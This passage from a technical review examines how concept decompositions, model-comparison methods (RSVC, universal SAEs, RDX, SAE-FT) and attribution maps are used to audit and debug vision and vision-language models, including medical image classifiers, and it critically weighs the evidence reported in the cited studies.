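The Waterbirds result is strong because nearly all of the gain came from removing the background concepts rather than from rebuilding the embeddings. On CelebA, removing the glasses concepts added only 0.2 percentage points for the worst group, and the gap between the average and the worst group grew from 3.2 to 7.5 points.

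On iWildCam, the edited embeddings tripled CLIP's accuracy to 18.8%, but they may have done so by making the model choose frequent classes more often, without helping it to recognise animals. The average share of animals recognised per class rose only from 0.002 to 0.006. With 182 classes, a classifier that gave the same answer for every picture would score about 0.0055 on this measure, and if that answer were a very common class, its accuracy could easily be 18.8%.

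As with the circuits, the researchers had to know what to look for, because they chose the concepts to remove by comparing them with texts such as "a waterbird with a land background". An auditor who didn't suspect the background would not have written those texts. The experiment also lacks a control that removes the same number of randomly chosen directions.

Zhao and colleagues argue that learning directions from the data avoids a weakness of fixed word lists. They prove that if no combination of the words can reproduce the true concepts, the reconstruction error cannot fall below a certain level. But the proof allows combinations with any number of words and negative weights. SpLiCE's 15,000 words can probably reproduce every direction in a 512-dimensional space that way, so the minimum error would be zero. The real limit on a word list is that combinations must be short and non-negative,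 which the proof doesn't address.

### Medical images

A shortcut in a medical model can lead to a missed diagnosis. Suppose a collection of skin photographs shows coloured plasters mostly beside harmless moles. A classifier might learn that a plaster means no cancer and score well on these photographs, but then miss a melanoma photographed next to a plaster. Medical audits also need more expertise, because an ordinary reader can recognise swimwear in a picture but not an irregular pigment network.

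An early example is MONET, which Kim, Gadgil and colleagues introduced in *Transparent medical image AI via an image–text foundation model grounded in medical literature* (2024). They trained their own CLIP-type model on 105,550 dermatological images with text from medical articles and textbooks, then used it to score how strongly each image shows a named concept. Board-certified dermatologists verified the annotations. The researchers used the scores to audit datasets and classifiers.

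MONET scores every concept separately, so it isn't strictly a decomposition. Its concepts don't compete for weight, which avoids the problem of one word standing in for a mixture of others. But several related concepts can score highly for the same feature, and the scores don't show how much of the image they leave unexplained.

SemanticLens, from *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* by Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), examines the parts of a trained model. For each neuron, it collects the images that activate it most and embeds them with a CLIP-type model, which gives the neuron a position in a space that people can search with words. Dreyer and colleagues used this to check a melanoma classifier against the ABCDE rule, which doctors use to assess a mole's asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution. They also found components tied to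 spurious correlations and could trace them to the training images responsible.

SemanticLens works without human judges, so it depends heavily on the model that supplies the embeddings. For skin lesions, it used a version of CLIP adapted to such images. If that model cannot distinguish a plaster from a patch of pale skin, the audit cannot separate them either.

In radiology, researchers have mainly used SAEs to explain how models write reports. *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues, 2024) decomposed the representations of a radiology image encoder and built reports from descriptions of the active latents. *Insights into a Radiology-Specialised Multimodal Large Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, 2025) used language models to name latents in MAIRA-2, a model that writes reports on chest X-rays. It found latents for pacemakers, tubes,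 an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. Changing the latents to steer the reports had mixed success, which fits Kulkarni and colleagues' finding that many clearly named latents steer poorly.

A latent for tubes would be a good starting point for a search for shortcuts, though this was not the main aim of either study. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a model could learn to report the condition based on the tube. An auditor could remove the tube latent from pictures of patients with a collapsed lung and check whether the model still reports it.

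CytoSAE, by Dasdelen, Lim and colleagues (2025), decomposes images of individual blood cells. The researchers trained it on more than 40,000 cells from circulating blood and found that it also worked on bone marrow, where medical experts confirmed that its concepts described relevant features. This is good evidence that a dictionary can transfer between related kinds of medical image. Both the encoder and the SAE were trained on blood-cell images, so the result doesn't show that a dictionary learned from ordinary photographs would work in medicine.

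The medical projects that report the clearest concepts began with models trained or adapted for the field. A general word list has few terms for cell nuclei or skin lesions, so its closest match could be as misleading as "tokyo" for a rickshaw. Even a specialised model's concepts still need expert review, because automatic names for latents on tissue slides were often unreliable in the tests by Meissen and colleagues.

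### Finding failures from outputs alone

An auditor without access to a model's activations can still look for its failures. In the search by Jain and colleagues, a questioner VLM learns to ask what the tested VLM gets wrong, with a larger VLM as the judge. The questioner generates several questions per image, and its reward for each is

R = a × (novelty of meaning + novelty of wording) × valid × wrong − b × invalid,

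where "valid", "wrong" and "invalid" are each 0 or 1, and a and b are constants. A question is valid if it is grammatical, asks only one thing, requires the image and has a clear answer. The questioner gains nothing from a valid question that the tested model answers correctly.

The novelty terms keep the questioner from repeating a successful question. Novelty of meaning is one minus the cosine similarity between the new question and the most similar earlier failure for the same image. Novelty of wording is 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of earlier questions that began the same way. For example, a question with a cosine similarity of 0.9 and an opening used four times before gets 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, while one with a similarity of 0.2 and a new opening gets 0.8 + 1 = 1.8.

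Jain and colleagues ran the search on 1,000 COCO photographs and compared it with simpler approaches, using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as both questioner and answerer. Without training, 32.2% of the questioner's valid questions led to wrong answers. Training the questioner on existing collections of difficult questions raised this to 37.0% but made the questions less varied. Many of the failures such a search finds may therefore be easy to find, and the number of failures alone is a poor measure of an audit's quality.

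A VLM then lists the skills required by each question the model failed, and further automatic steps group these skills into broader categories. An auditor might learn that the model is weak at reading signs or judging positions. But the categories only describe the questions, so they don't explain why the model failed. Two failures in the same category could have entirely different causes, and one shortcut could produce failures in several categories.

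Output-based methods can also miss a bias if the test images share it. Choi and Lim give the example of a class of birds that appears mostly over the ocean in the training data. If every test picture also shows them over the ocean, a model that has learned to recognise water will pass. The questioner can vary its questions but can't add a picture of the same bird in a forest. A concept profile can reveal the pattern even if the model makes no errors, because it shows that "ocean" is active in nearly every picture of the class.

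Profiling a dataset doesn't require access to the model under audit. ConceptScope and SpLiCE use an open CLIP model to examine the data, so a hospital could profile its X-ray collection before sending it to a company with a closed model. An auditor does need access to the model itself to check whether it represents a concept such as the ocean internally, or to remove that concept and see whether the answer changes. If the model is closed, an auditor can still use the profile to decide which pictures to look for, such as birds photographed away from water, and test the model on them.

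Unlike a search through a concept dictionary, a search that starts from the model's outputs can find an error even when no word or latent describes its cause. Each confirmed failure is also direct evidence of how the model behaves, whereas a strange entry in a concept profile may only be an artifact of the dictionary. For an auditor with access to both, it makes sense to use the outputs to find errors and the concepts to look for their causes, and to search the profiles separately for patterns that the test images could never expose.

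## Comparing two models through their concepts

When developers replace one version of a model with another, they usually check whether its accuracy has changed, but two models can have the same accuracy and still represent pictures differently. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) compared DINO and MAE, two vision transformers that both classified bird photographs with 71.2% accuracy. DINO had a concept for the tails of blue jays that the researchers could not reproduce well from MAE's activations.

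### What a similarity score leaves out

Because each model has its own representation space, dimension 12 in one has nothing to do with dimension 12 in another, and the two spaces may not even have the same number of dimensions. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a widely used similarity score, gets around this by comparing how the models relate images to each other. If X and Y contain the two models' embeddings of the same images, one row per image and with the average embedding subtracted, then

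CKA = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖).

XXᵀ is a table of the inner products between all pairs of images in the first model, and YYᵀ is the same table for the second. The brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the products, so CKA is the cosine between the two tables. It is 1 if the models relate the images to each other in the same way. Rotating a model's whole space or enlarging it evenly does not change it.

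A single similarity score such as CKA can miss the change that matters. Suppose a developer compares two models on 1,000 photographs, five of which show walking frames. The old model places these five near photographs of people standing, and the new one places them near photographs of people in wheelchairs. Only about 1% of the entries in each model's table of pairwise similarities involve one of the five photographs, so CKA could stay close to 0.99. A low score would show that the models differ, but not whether they differ on wheelchairs, backgrounds or everything.

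Researchers have looked for differences between models by learning a dictionary for each model and matching the concepts, by training one dictionary for several models, or by searching directly for images that only one of the models groups together.

### RSVC: predicting one model's concepts from the other

RSVC, the method of Kondapaneni and colleagues, learns a separate dictionary for each model, one image class at a time:

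1. It collects the images that a model assigns to the class, right or wrong, and cuts each into 16 patches.
2. Matrix factorisation finds ten concepts in that model's activations on the patches. The second model gets its own ten concepts in the same way.
3. RSVC combines the two sets of patches and computes every concept's weight on all of them.
4. A linear regression learns to predict the second model's concept weights, U₂, from the first model's activations, A₁. It minimises

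   (1/n)‖A₁W − U₂‖² + λ‖W‖₁,

   where n is the number of patches and the penalty sets many entries of W to zero.
5. On new images, the correlation between the predicted and actual weights of a concept is its similarity score. RSVC then repeats the regression in the other direction.

Predicting concepts from the full activations is much slower than correlating the two models' concepts with each other, but it avoids false mismatches when the dictionaries divide the same content differently. For example, if one dictionary has a single concept for dogs' ears and snouts and the other has a concept for each, no pair correlates well even though both models represent the same things.

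An average correlation can still hide an important difference, as an invented example shows. Suppose the second model has a "wheelchair" concept:

| Patch | Actual weight in model 2 | Weight predicted from model 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Another wheelchair | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Walking frame | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Chair | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The correlation is 0.76, which would not stand out, since most concepts in the real comparisons scored above 0.6. Yet the prediction from model 1 barely separates a walking frame from a wheelchair. RSVC therefore shows the patches whose weights the regression most overestimates or underestimates, and in this example it would show the walking frame first.

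Kondapaneni and colleagues tested RSVC on a difference they had created. They trained two networks to recognise birds and added a pink square to some of the training pictures. For the first network, the square appeared on 70% of the pictures of common eiders, a kind of duck, so it helped to identify them. For the second, it appeared on half of all pictures, whatever the species. RSVC found a pink-square concept in the first network. When it predicted that concept's weights from the second network, they had a correlation of about zero with the actual weights. Two other eider concepts, for the plumage and the water, had high scores, so RSVC correctly singled out the square as the difference.

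With ordinary models, the differences are subtler. A ResNet-50 had a concept for hands lifting barbells. A regression predicting that concept from a small vision transformer overestimated it on pictures of weight plates and underestimated it on pictures of people among gym equipment. Kondapaneni and colleagues suggest that the transformer doesn't represent "hands lifting weights" as a separate feature.

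To see whether such differences affect the output, they replaced a concept's weights with those predicted from the other model, rebuilt the activations and classified the images again. As a baseline, they did the same with weights predicted from the model's own activations. Poorly predicted concepts changed the classifications more, provided the concept was important to the model. This is useful evidence because a low correlation alone could come from patches where the concept hardly matters.

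A high similarity score is weaker evidence than a low one. It shows that some weighted sum of one model's activations tracks the other model's concept, which could be true even if the first model never uses that sum. In another experiment, Kondapaneni and colleagues trained a network without any of the 169 classes of waterbirds, then fitted only its final classifier on all the birds. Its accuracy was 25%, compared with 34% for a network trained on everything, but the number of dissimilar concepts rose only slightly. A developer relying on RSVC could therefore have missed a change that lowered accuracy by nine percentage points.

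Random variation in training is another problem. Two DINO models that differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning had an average concept similarity of 0.89, compared with 0.80 for DINO and MAE. Changing the seed alone therefore produced more than half of the shortfall from a perfect score seen between DINO and MAE. RSVC is also slow, taking about 20 hours on one graphics card to compare two ResNets on all ImageNet classes.

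### Universal SAEs: one dictionary for several models

Matching would be unnecessary if latent 17 had the same meaning in every model. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to achieve this by giving each model its own encoder and decoder but making them all use the same latents. Each training step works as follows:

1. It picks one model i at random and encodes that model's activations into latents, Z⁽ⁱ⁾, using TopK.
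2. From these latents, the decoder of every model j tries to reconstruct the activations of its own model, A⁽ʲ⁾.
3. The loss adds up the errors over all the models:

   L = Σⱼ ‖A⁽ʲ⁾ − Z⁽ⁱ⁾D⁽ʲ⁾‖,

   where the rows of D⁽ʲ⁾ are the concept vectors of model j. Training then updates the encoder and decoder of model i.

Thasarathan and colleagues trained a dictionary of 6,144 latents on DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer supervised with ImageNet labels. Latents computed from one model have to describe what the other models represent in the same image, which pushes the encoders to use each latent for the same concept. Training took about three days on one graphics card.

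To find out which concepts the models share, they counted how often each latent was active in each model and computed its firing entropy:

FE = −(1/log M) Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where M is the number of models and pᵢ is the share of the latent's activations that came from model i. With three models, a latent that is equally active in all of them scores 1, one that is equally active in two and never in the third scores 0.63, and one that is active in a single model scores 0. More than 1,000 latents scored close to 1, a second group clustered around 0.6, and few scored below 0.2.

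The few latents specific to one model are the most interesting for a comparison. Some latents active only in DINOv2 responded to lines converging towards a vanishing point, to scenes photographed at an angle, or to the top faces of boxes. Thasarathan and colleagues think this is because DINOv2's training rewards consistent representations of different views and crops of the same picture. Latents specific to SigLIP responded both to an object and to writing about it, which is plausible for a model trained on captions.

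Training favours shared concepts, because each input can use only a limited number of latents, and a latent that helps reconstruct the activations of all three models reduces the loss more than one that helps with a single model. The dictionary may therefore leave out many of the differences a developer is looking for, so the small number of model-specific latents doesn't show that the models are nearly alike.

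A latent could also be active equally often in every model but on different patches, so equal frequency doesn't show that the models respond to the same things. Thasarathan and colleagues counted how often a latent that was active in one model was also active on the same patch in the other two. On average, this was true of 27% of activations in DINOv2, 33% in the vision transformer and 34% in SigLIP. The share was between 50% and 80% for the roughly 100 concepts that contributed most to the reconstruction.

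A latent can mean different things in different models even when all of them use it, so a developer who reads only its name would miss the difference. For each model, Thasarathan and colleagues generated an image that activated the same latent as strongly as possible. For "brown grass", some models' images also contained birds. For simple shapes such as curves, DINOv2's images showed the shapes much larger than other models' images did.

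They also looked for the universal concepts in SAEs trained on each model alone. Counting a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match, they found 38% of the concepts for the vision transformer, 26% for DINOv2 and 23% for SigLIP. They take the low overlap as a sign that joint training finds concepts that separate training may miss. That is possible, but separately trained SAEs often learn different concepts from each other anyway. They used random vectors as the baseline, but a second separately trained SAE would have been more informative.

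### RDX: looking for the disagreements

In *Representational Difference Explanations*, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) argue that dictionaries are a poor way to compare similar models. To support this, they trained a small network on handwritten 3s, 5s and 8s and saved it once during training, at 94% accuracy, and again at the end, at 98%. A good comparison should show which digits the earlier checkpoint confuses.

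Matrix factorisation with three concepts per checkpoint did not show this. When the researchers displayed the nine images with the largest weights for each concept, the two checkpoints' explanations were indistinguishable. K-means clustering, illustrated with the images nearest each cluster's centre, did not distinguish them either. An SAE gave different images for the two checkpoints, but the earlier checkpoint's groups looked less mixed, which would suggest that it was the better model.

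The images with the largest weights don't show the difference between the two checkpoints because they are the clearest examples, and both checkpoints agree on them. Both had a concept for 5s, and in each case its nine strongest images were all 5s. Among images with smaller weights, the earlier checkpoint gave this concept more weight on 3s and 8s than the final one did.

The test is mostly evidence against explaining a concept by its top images, since the factorisation had captured the difference in its weights. RSVC's display of the most overestimated and underestimated patches is designed for this situation, but the published comparison doesn't include it. The SAE had only three latents, one for each explanation, so its failure is weak evidence against dictionaries with thousands.

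RDX, the alternative that Kondapaneni and colleagues propose, has no dictionary. It looks for sets of images that are close together in model A and far apart in model B:

1. For each image, it ranks all the others by their distance in A, with the nearest ranked 1, and does the same in B. Ranks make the two models comparable even if distances in one are much larger.
2. For each pair of images i and j, it computes the difference

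   G = tanh(γ × (a − b) / min(a, b)),

   where a and b are the ranks of j in A and B. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1, and γ controls how quickly it gets there.
3. It converts G into an affinity, e^(−5G), which is large for pairs that are closer in A, and averages the two affinities for each pair.
4. It groups the images by affinity, drops the group with the lowest average, and shows nine images from each of the others.

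Dividing by the smaller rank makes the method concentrate on close neighbours. With γ = 0.05, two pairs whose ranks differ by the same amount get very different results:

| Rank in A | Rank in B | (a − b) / min(a, b) | G | Affinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 600 | −0.2 | −0.01 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 101 | −100 | −1.00 | 148 |

The images in the first pair are far apart in both models, so the change hardly matters. In the second pair, one image is the other's nearest neighbour in A but is not among its 100 nearest in B.

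For the digits, RDX found unusual 3s, 5s and 8s that the earlier checkpoint placed together and the final one separated. It also found difficult 3s and 5s that only the final checkpoint grouped correctly, but no such group of 8s. This agrees with a separate check in which classifiers trained on the two representations gave the same answer for 98% of the 8s but only 95% of the 3s and 5s.

The researchers also created differences between versions of a model that described birds by 112 named concepts. When they deleted "spotted wing" from one version, RDX showed that this version mixed spotted and unspotted birds, while the complete version grouped spotted birds together. Matrix factorisation produced much the same groups for both versions, and those groups were unrelated to spots.

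To measure success over many comparisons, the researchers took the pairs of images within each explanation for model A and counted how many were closer in A than in B. RDX beat all the dictionary methods on this measure, but it searches for almost exactly such pairs, while the dictionary methods choose images by other criteria. The researchers also used this measure to choose γ. They acknowledge that two methods can score alike and still focus on different things, so the deliberately created differences are better evidence for RDX than the scores.

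#### DINO against DINOv2, and CLIP against CLIP-iNat

Kondapaneni and colleagues then applied RDX to models whose differences they did not know. On ImageNet pictures of gibbons, siamangs and spider monkeys, DINOv2 had separate groups for tan gibbons, white-cheeked gibbons and siamangs in varied surroundings. The groups specific to the older DINO depended more on the setting or image quality, such as siamangs on grass, primates behind fences and blurred shots taken through glass. This suggests that DINOv2 relies less on the background. But simple classifiers trained on the two representations were about equally accurate (92.1% for DINOv2 and 91.8% for DINO), so the difference had little effect on this task.

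The clearest result came from comparing CLIP with CLIP-iNat, a version fine-tuned on photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist. A classifier distinguishing four maple species was 79.6% accurate with CLIP-iNat's representation and 75.2% accurate with CLIP's. RDX found five groups of images specific to each model. In CLIP-iNat's groups, 43 of the 45 images shown belonged to the most common species in their group, compared with only 25 in CLIP's groups. Fine-tuning had thus made the representation group leaves more by species, while CLIP seemed to group them more by colour and season.

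Even here, only some of the groups corresponded to differences in classification. For one group of bushy maples near rocks and water, the classifier was right on eight of nine images with CLIP-iNat and four of nine with CLIP. For two groups of leaves in autumn colours, both models did reasonably well. Judging by its name, the published CLIP-iNat model had also been fine-tuned on ImageNet, so the iNaturalist photographs may not account for every difference.

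On crows and ravens, the fine-tuned model was no better than CLIP, scoring 78.7% against CLIP's 79.0%, but RDX still found groups specific to each model. For example, only CLIP had a distinct group for footprints in mud and snow. RDX will nearly always find some difference between two models, so a developer has to check separately whether it matters.

RDX can first align the two models, which helps to distinguish a missing concept from a less prominent one. It learns a linear transformation of one model's embeddings that maximizes their CKA with the other's, then compares the models. Without alignment, RDX found a group of maples in autumn foliage in CLIP but not in CLIP-iNat. The group disappeared after alignment, so CLIP-iNat still contained the information, but less prominently.

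RDX needs no training and takes only about 33 seconds for 5,000 bird images. But its memory use grows with the square of the number of images, and Kondapaneni and colleagues have not tried it on larger sets. Its explanations are groups of images, so someone has to decide what the images in each group have in common.

### Before and after fine-tuning

Comparison may be easier when one model is a fine-tuned version of the other. The new model starts from the old one's weights, so a dictionary learned from the original may still describe both, which would let a developer compare each latent's activations in the two models. Thasarathan and colleagues mention another option, a crosscoder, which is an SAE that other researchers trained jointly on a model before and after fine-tuning.

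*Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (2024) introduced PatchSAE and used it to study CLIP and MaPLe, which adapts CLIP by adding trained prompt vectors. The paper describes adaptation as selectively remapping existing concepts. If that is right, a "wheelchair" latent would still respond to wheelchairs after adaptation but might count towards a different answer. Since MaPLe leaves CLIP's original weights unchanged, this result may not extend to fine-tuning that changes them.

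Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) examined that case in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*. They trained an SAE on the image embeddings of the original CLIP and applied it to several versions fine-tuned on ImageNet. In the table, unexplained variance is the share of variance that the SAE fails to reconstruct, and overlap measures how many of an image's active latents stay the same.

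| Model | CKA with the original | Unexplained variance | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.19 |
| Average of original and fine-tuned weights | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty on changed embeddings | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| SAE-FT | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.78 |

The penalty in the fourth row is the squared distance between an image's old and new embeddings. It kept CKA at 1.00, but the overlap was only 0.67, so many of the active latents had changed. The low overlap may overstate the change in meaning, because the SAE keeps only the 16 highest latents for each image. If the sixteenth has an activation of 0.31 and the seventeenth 0.30, a tiny shift can swap them. Comparing how much the activations changed would show whether the replaced latents were important.

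An overlap of 0.19 is not enough to establish Morelli and colleagues' conclusion that ordinary fine-tuning erases about 80% of the original concepts. With an unexplained variance of 1.28, the dictionary reconstructs the new embeddings less accurately than their average would, so the active latents no longer reliably show what the embeddings contain. The model may still represent many of the same concepts in other directions. Rotation alone would have left CKA at 1, so the fall to 0.40 does show that the relations between images changed considerably. Finding out which concepts survived would require training a new dictionary or using a method that works across different spaces, such as RSVC or RDX.

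SAE-FT, the method that Morelli and colleagues propose, keeps the old dictionary usable by including it in the fine-tuning loss:

L = classification loss + λ₁‖Δr − W_decΔs‖² + λ₂ × (average activation over latents, counting only those inactive before).

Here Δr is the change in an image's embedding, Δs is the change in its latents, and W_dec contains the concept vectors. The second term is small if the concept vectors can account for the change in the embedding. The third term penalizes activating latents that were inactive for that image in the original CLIP. Latents that were already active can still increase or decrease.

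In one example, the original CLIP misclassified a pirate ship as a schooner. Its "schooner" latent was the strongest, followed by "pirate ship". After SAE-FT, the two latents switched order and the model classified the image correctly. The "schooner" latent remained active, which makes sense because the two kinds of ship look alike.

SAE-FT raised accuracy on ImageNet from 68.3% to 82.9%. On four harder test sets, including sketches and other artistic renditions, its average accuracy was 64.6%, compared with 59.5% for the original model and 59.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. But the simple penalty on changed embeddings reached 82.8% on ImageNet and 64.5% on the harder sets, so the concepts added very little beyond the benefit of keeping the embeddings close to the original. The results also depended on the SAE. Using 32 active latents instead of 16, with no other adjustment, lowered accuracy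 on the artistic renditions from 78.5% to 72.0%.

The stronger argument for SAE-FT is that it makes the old and new models easier to compare. Developers can describe both models with the same concepts after using either SAE-FT or the simple penalty, since the penalty's unexplained variance is slightly lower than SAE-FT's. But SAE-FT changes fewer latents, so developers have fewer to inspect.

### Checking an update before release

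Suppose the developers of a LLaVA-type assistant have fine-tuned its image encoder and want to know what changed. It is easiest to start with photographs on which the two versions give different answers. If several of these contain walking frames, RDX can show whether the new encoder groups them with photographs of wheelchairs. If the old dictionary reconstructs the new activations about as well as it did the old ones, the developers can also compare the "wheelchair" latent directly between the two versions.

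Auditors can also measure accuracy separately for each concept, which doesn't require any match between the two models' directions. *Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool for this. A user labels some image patches as showing a concept, such as a shadow on a road, and a small network learns to find more of them. The user can then compare how well different models perform on images with shadows. This would make it easy to spot an update that improves average accuracy but causes more mistakes in shadows.

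A difference in concepts still needs two checks before a changed answer can be attributed to the update. The first is to repeat the fine-tuning with a different random seed. If the two new versions differ from each other as much as they differ from the old one, the change may be due to chance. The second is to remove the concept that seems responsible. If a "wheelchair" latent made the new version answer "sitting" for a person with a walking frame, removing it should bring back "standing". RSVC's replacement test is a similar check for classifiers.

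With this evidence, developers could reasonably claim that the new encoder confuses walking frames with wheelchairs more often on the photographs they tested, and that this confusion causes some of the new errors. They could not rule out other changes, because RDX compares only the images it receives, RSVC barely detected the removal of all waterbirds from a network's training data, and a universal SAE tends to favour concepts the models share.

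The published tests of all three methods also concern image encoders and classifiers. If the developers had fine-tuned only LLaVA's language model, the encoder would be the same in both versions, and comparing its concepts would show no difference, however much the answers had changed. The developers would have to compare activations inside the language model.

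## Concept decompositions compared with attribution maps

Debugging with concepts requires a dictionary that someone has built, named and tested, while an attribution map requires only a model, an image and an output to explain. A decomposition is worth the extra work only if it reveals causes that a map can't show, or helps people find faults they would otherwise miss.

### How attribution methods score an image

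Most attribution methods start from F(x), the score that a model gives to one output for an image x. The simplest map shows the input gradient, |∂F/∂xᵢ|, which measures how much the score would change if pixel i changed slightly. These maps tend to look noisy, because the gradient can differ a lot between nearly identical images. SmoothGrad adds different random noise to N copies of the image and averages their gradients:

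(1/N) Σₙ ∇F(x + noiseₙ).

Both methods measure the effect of small changes, so they can miss a feature when the score has already reached its limit. Integrated gradients avoids this by starting from a baseline image x̄, often a black one, and adding up the gradients as the baseline gradually turns into the real image:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα.

An invented image with two pixels shows the difference. The pixels' brightnesses, x₁ and x₂, are both 1, and the model's score for "wheelchair" is F = min(1, 2x₁ + x₂). The score is capped at 1 and 2x₁ + x₂ is 3, so a small change to either pixel leaves the score at 1.

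| Method | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Integrated gradients, white baseline | 0 | 0 |

Along the path from the black baseline to the image, the gradients are 2 and 1 for the first third and zero after that, so the pixels get 2 × 1/3 and 1 × 1/3. With this method, the values always add up to the difference between the scores for the image and the baseline. With a white baseline, both pixels get zero because the image is identical to the baseline. For the same reason, the pixels of a black walking frame would get no credit with a black baseline.

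Grad-CAM uses the activations of a late layer instead of pixels. In a convolutional image classifier, this layer has many channels, and each channel k is a small grid Aᵏ that records where one learned pattern appears. Grad-CAM gives each channel a weight aₖ, the average gradient of the score over its grid, and displays

ReLU(Σₖ aₖAᵏ).

The map is coarse but usually easier to read than a pixel map. Because it adds the channels together, it doesn't show which patterns the model detected. A region can be equally bright whether the model detected spokes or a seat there.

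Transformers offer a further kind of map. When a generative VLM predicts a word, each attention head collects information from the image patches as a weighted sum,

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ,

where aₚ is the attention weight for patch p and vₚ is a vector that carries the information from that patch. An attention map displays only the weights, often averaged over heads and layers. A patch with a high weight may still matter little, for example because its vector is short or because later layers ignore it. Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2026), in *DEX-AR*, cite several studies which found that attention weights alone may not reliably indicate importance.

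### Maps for models that write

A classifier has one score per class, but a generative VLM produces a series of tokens, and many of them hardly depend on the image. After "Leonardo da", the next word is easy to guess without seeing the painting. Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, therefore compare each token's probability with the real image and with a completely blurred one:

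log P(token | image) − log P(token | blurred image).

They keep the tokens for which this difference is large and search for a mask that covers a small part of the image. Hiding that part should make the tokens unlikely, and showing only that part should keep them likely.

Standard tests of attribution maps use the same idea. The deletion test removes pixels in order of importance, and the insertion test adds them to a blurred image in the same order. Each test's score is the area under the curve of the model's output, so a good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) extends these tests to the words of the question for VLMs that reason at length. It changes the input in at most 20 groups because testing every token separately would take too many model runs.

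On questions from MMVP, Xing and colleagues' maps for LLaVA-1.5 scored 0.366 on deletion and 0.811 on insertion, compared with 0.679 and 0.441 for Grad-CAM. The comparison favours their method because it optimises nearly the same quantities. They also had to discard 65% of the MMVP questions, keeping only those where every model they studied gave an answer that clearly depended on the image. An attribution map will highlight something even when the model ignores the image, so it makes sense to repeat the question with a blurred image before interpreting the map.

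DEX-AR, a method by Bousselham and colleagues, uses gradients to produce a map for each token. At every layer, it converts the model's intermediate representation into word scores and measures how the chosen word's score depends on the attention weights. It weights each attention head by its largest gradient for an image patch minus its largest gradient for a text token, or by zero if the result is negative, which removes heads that mainly process text. A similar calculation for each token makes "floral" and "dress" count more than "the" in the map for a whole sentence. On a test set that marks which tokens come from the image, this filtering raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 9.16 to 96.12.

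*Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces EAGLE, which needs only the probabilities of the output tokens, not gradients or activations. EAGLE divides the image into regions and ranks them one at a time. At each step, it picks the region that does most to make the chosen words likely when the model is given only the selected regions, and unlikely when it is given only the others. Ranking 64 regions takes 2,080 runs of the model.

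EAGLE took an average of 283 seconds to explain one object word in a LLaVA-1.5 caption, while TAM, a method based on activations, took 1.7 seconds. But the brightest point of EAGLE's map fell inside the box around the named object 80.5% of the time, compared with 18.2% for TAM and 66.2% for a version of Xing and colleagues' method. EAGLE doesn't optimise this measure, so the result is more convincing than its good deletion and insertion scores. However, the measure assumes that the model used the object it named, which may be false when the model is wrong.

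### From where to what

The argument for using concepts instead of maps has three premises:

1. An attribution map shows how much each part of an image influenced an output.
2. A model can give a wrong answer because it represented the right part of the image as the wrong thing.
3. That part can have the same influence whichever way the model represented it.

If all three premises are true, a map can't identify this kind of error by itself. The first describes what a map is. For attention maps, the third follows from the weighted sum, because the weights can stay the same while the vectors change. *Beyond Attention Maps* (2026) describes such cases in medical VLMs. It compares pairs of liver scans, taken with and without a contrast agent, where a model answered correctly only on the scan with the agent. The attention maps for the two scans were very similar, so they did not explain why the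 model's answers differed.

Gradient-based maps can have the same problem. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs after swapping the labels of 10% of the training pictures. For mislabelled pictures, they compared this network's maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. The similarity ranged from 0.73 to 0.99 across the methods, where 1 means identical. The maps therefore gave little sign of whether a network had learned to call the animal a dog or a bird. However, the network may have ignored some of the wrong labels, which would also keep the maps similar.

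The evidence for the second premise is less direct. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (Zhang, Khayatkhoei et al., 2025) tested four VLMs with questions about writing in photographs. In most layers, the box containing the answer received clearly more attention than the average box of the same size, and the effect was about as strong for wrong answers as for right ones. LLaVA-1.5 attended to the smallest writing but had trouble reading it. Its accuracy on that writing rose from 39.4% to 70.0% when it was also given an enlarged crop of the correct region.

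*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports something similar for counting. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters attended to the relevant details in pictures of three-legged animals, flags and car logos, but still often gave the wrong number. In both studies, knowing where the model attended was not enough to explain the error. But neither study shows that the model represented the region as some other nameable thing. If writing is too small to read, a decomposition might lack the correct concept without containing a wrong one.

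A map can reveal other errors, where the model focuses on the wrong location. In an example from Xing and colleagues, a VLM described a flower as yellow, and the map showed that the model had focused on the pistil instead of the petals. *Do MLLMs Really See It* (2026) found that models that attended more to the relevant region answered more questions correctly, and that weakening this attention lowered accuracy. In the visual puzzles of *Mind's Eye* (2026), attention to the correct option had a correlation of 0.34 with answering correctly, which accounts for about 12% of the variation. Even in the quarter of cases with the most attention to the correct option, accuracy was 35.7%, compared with over 80% for people.

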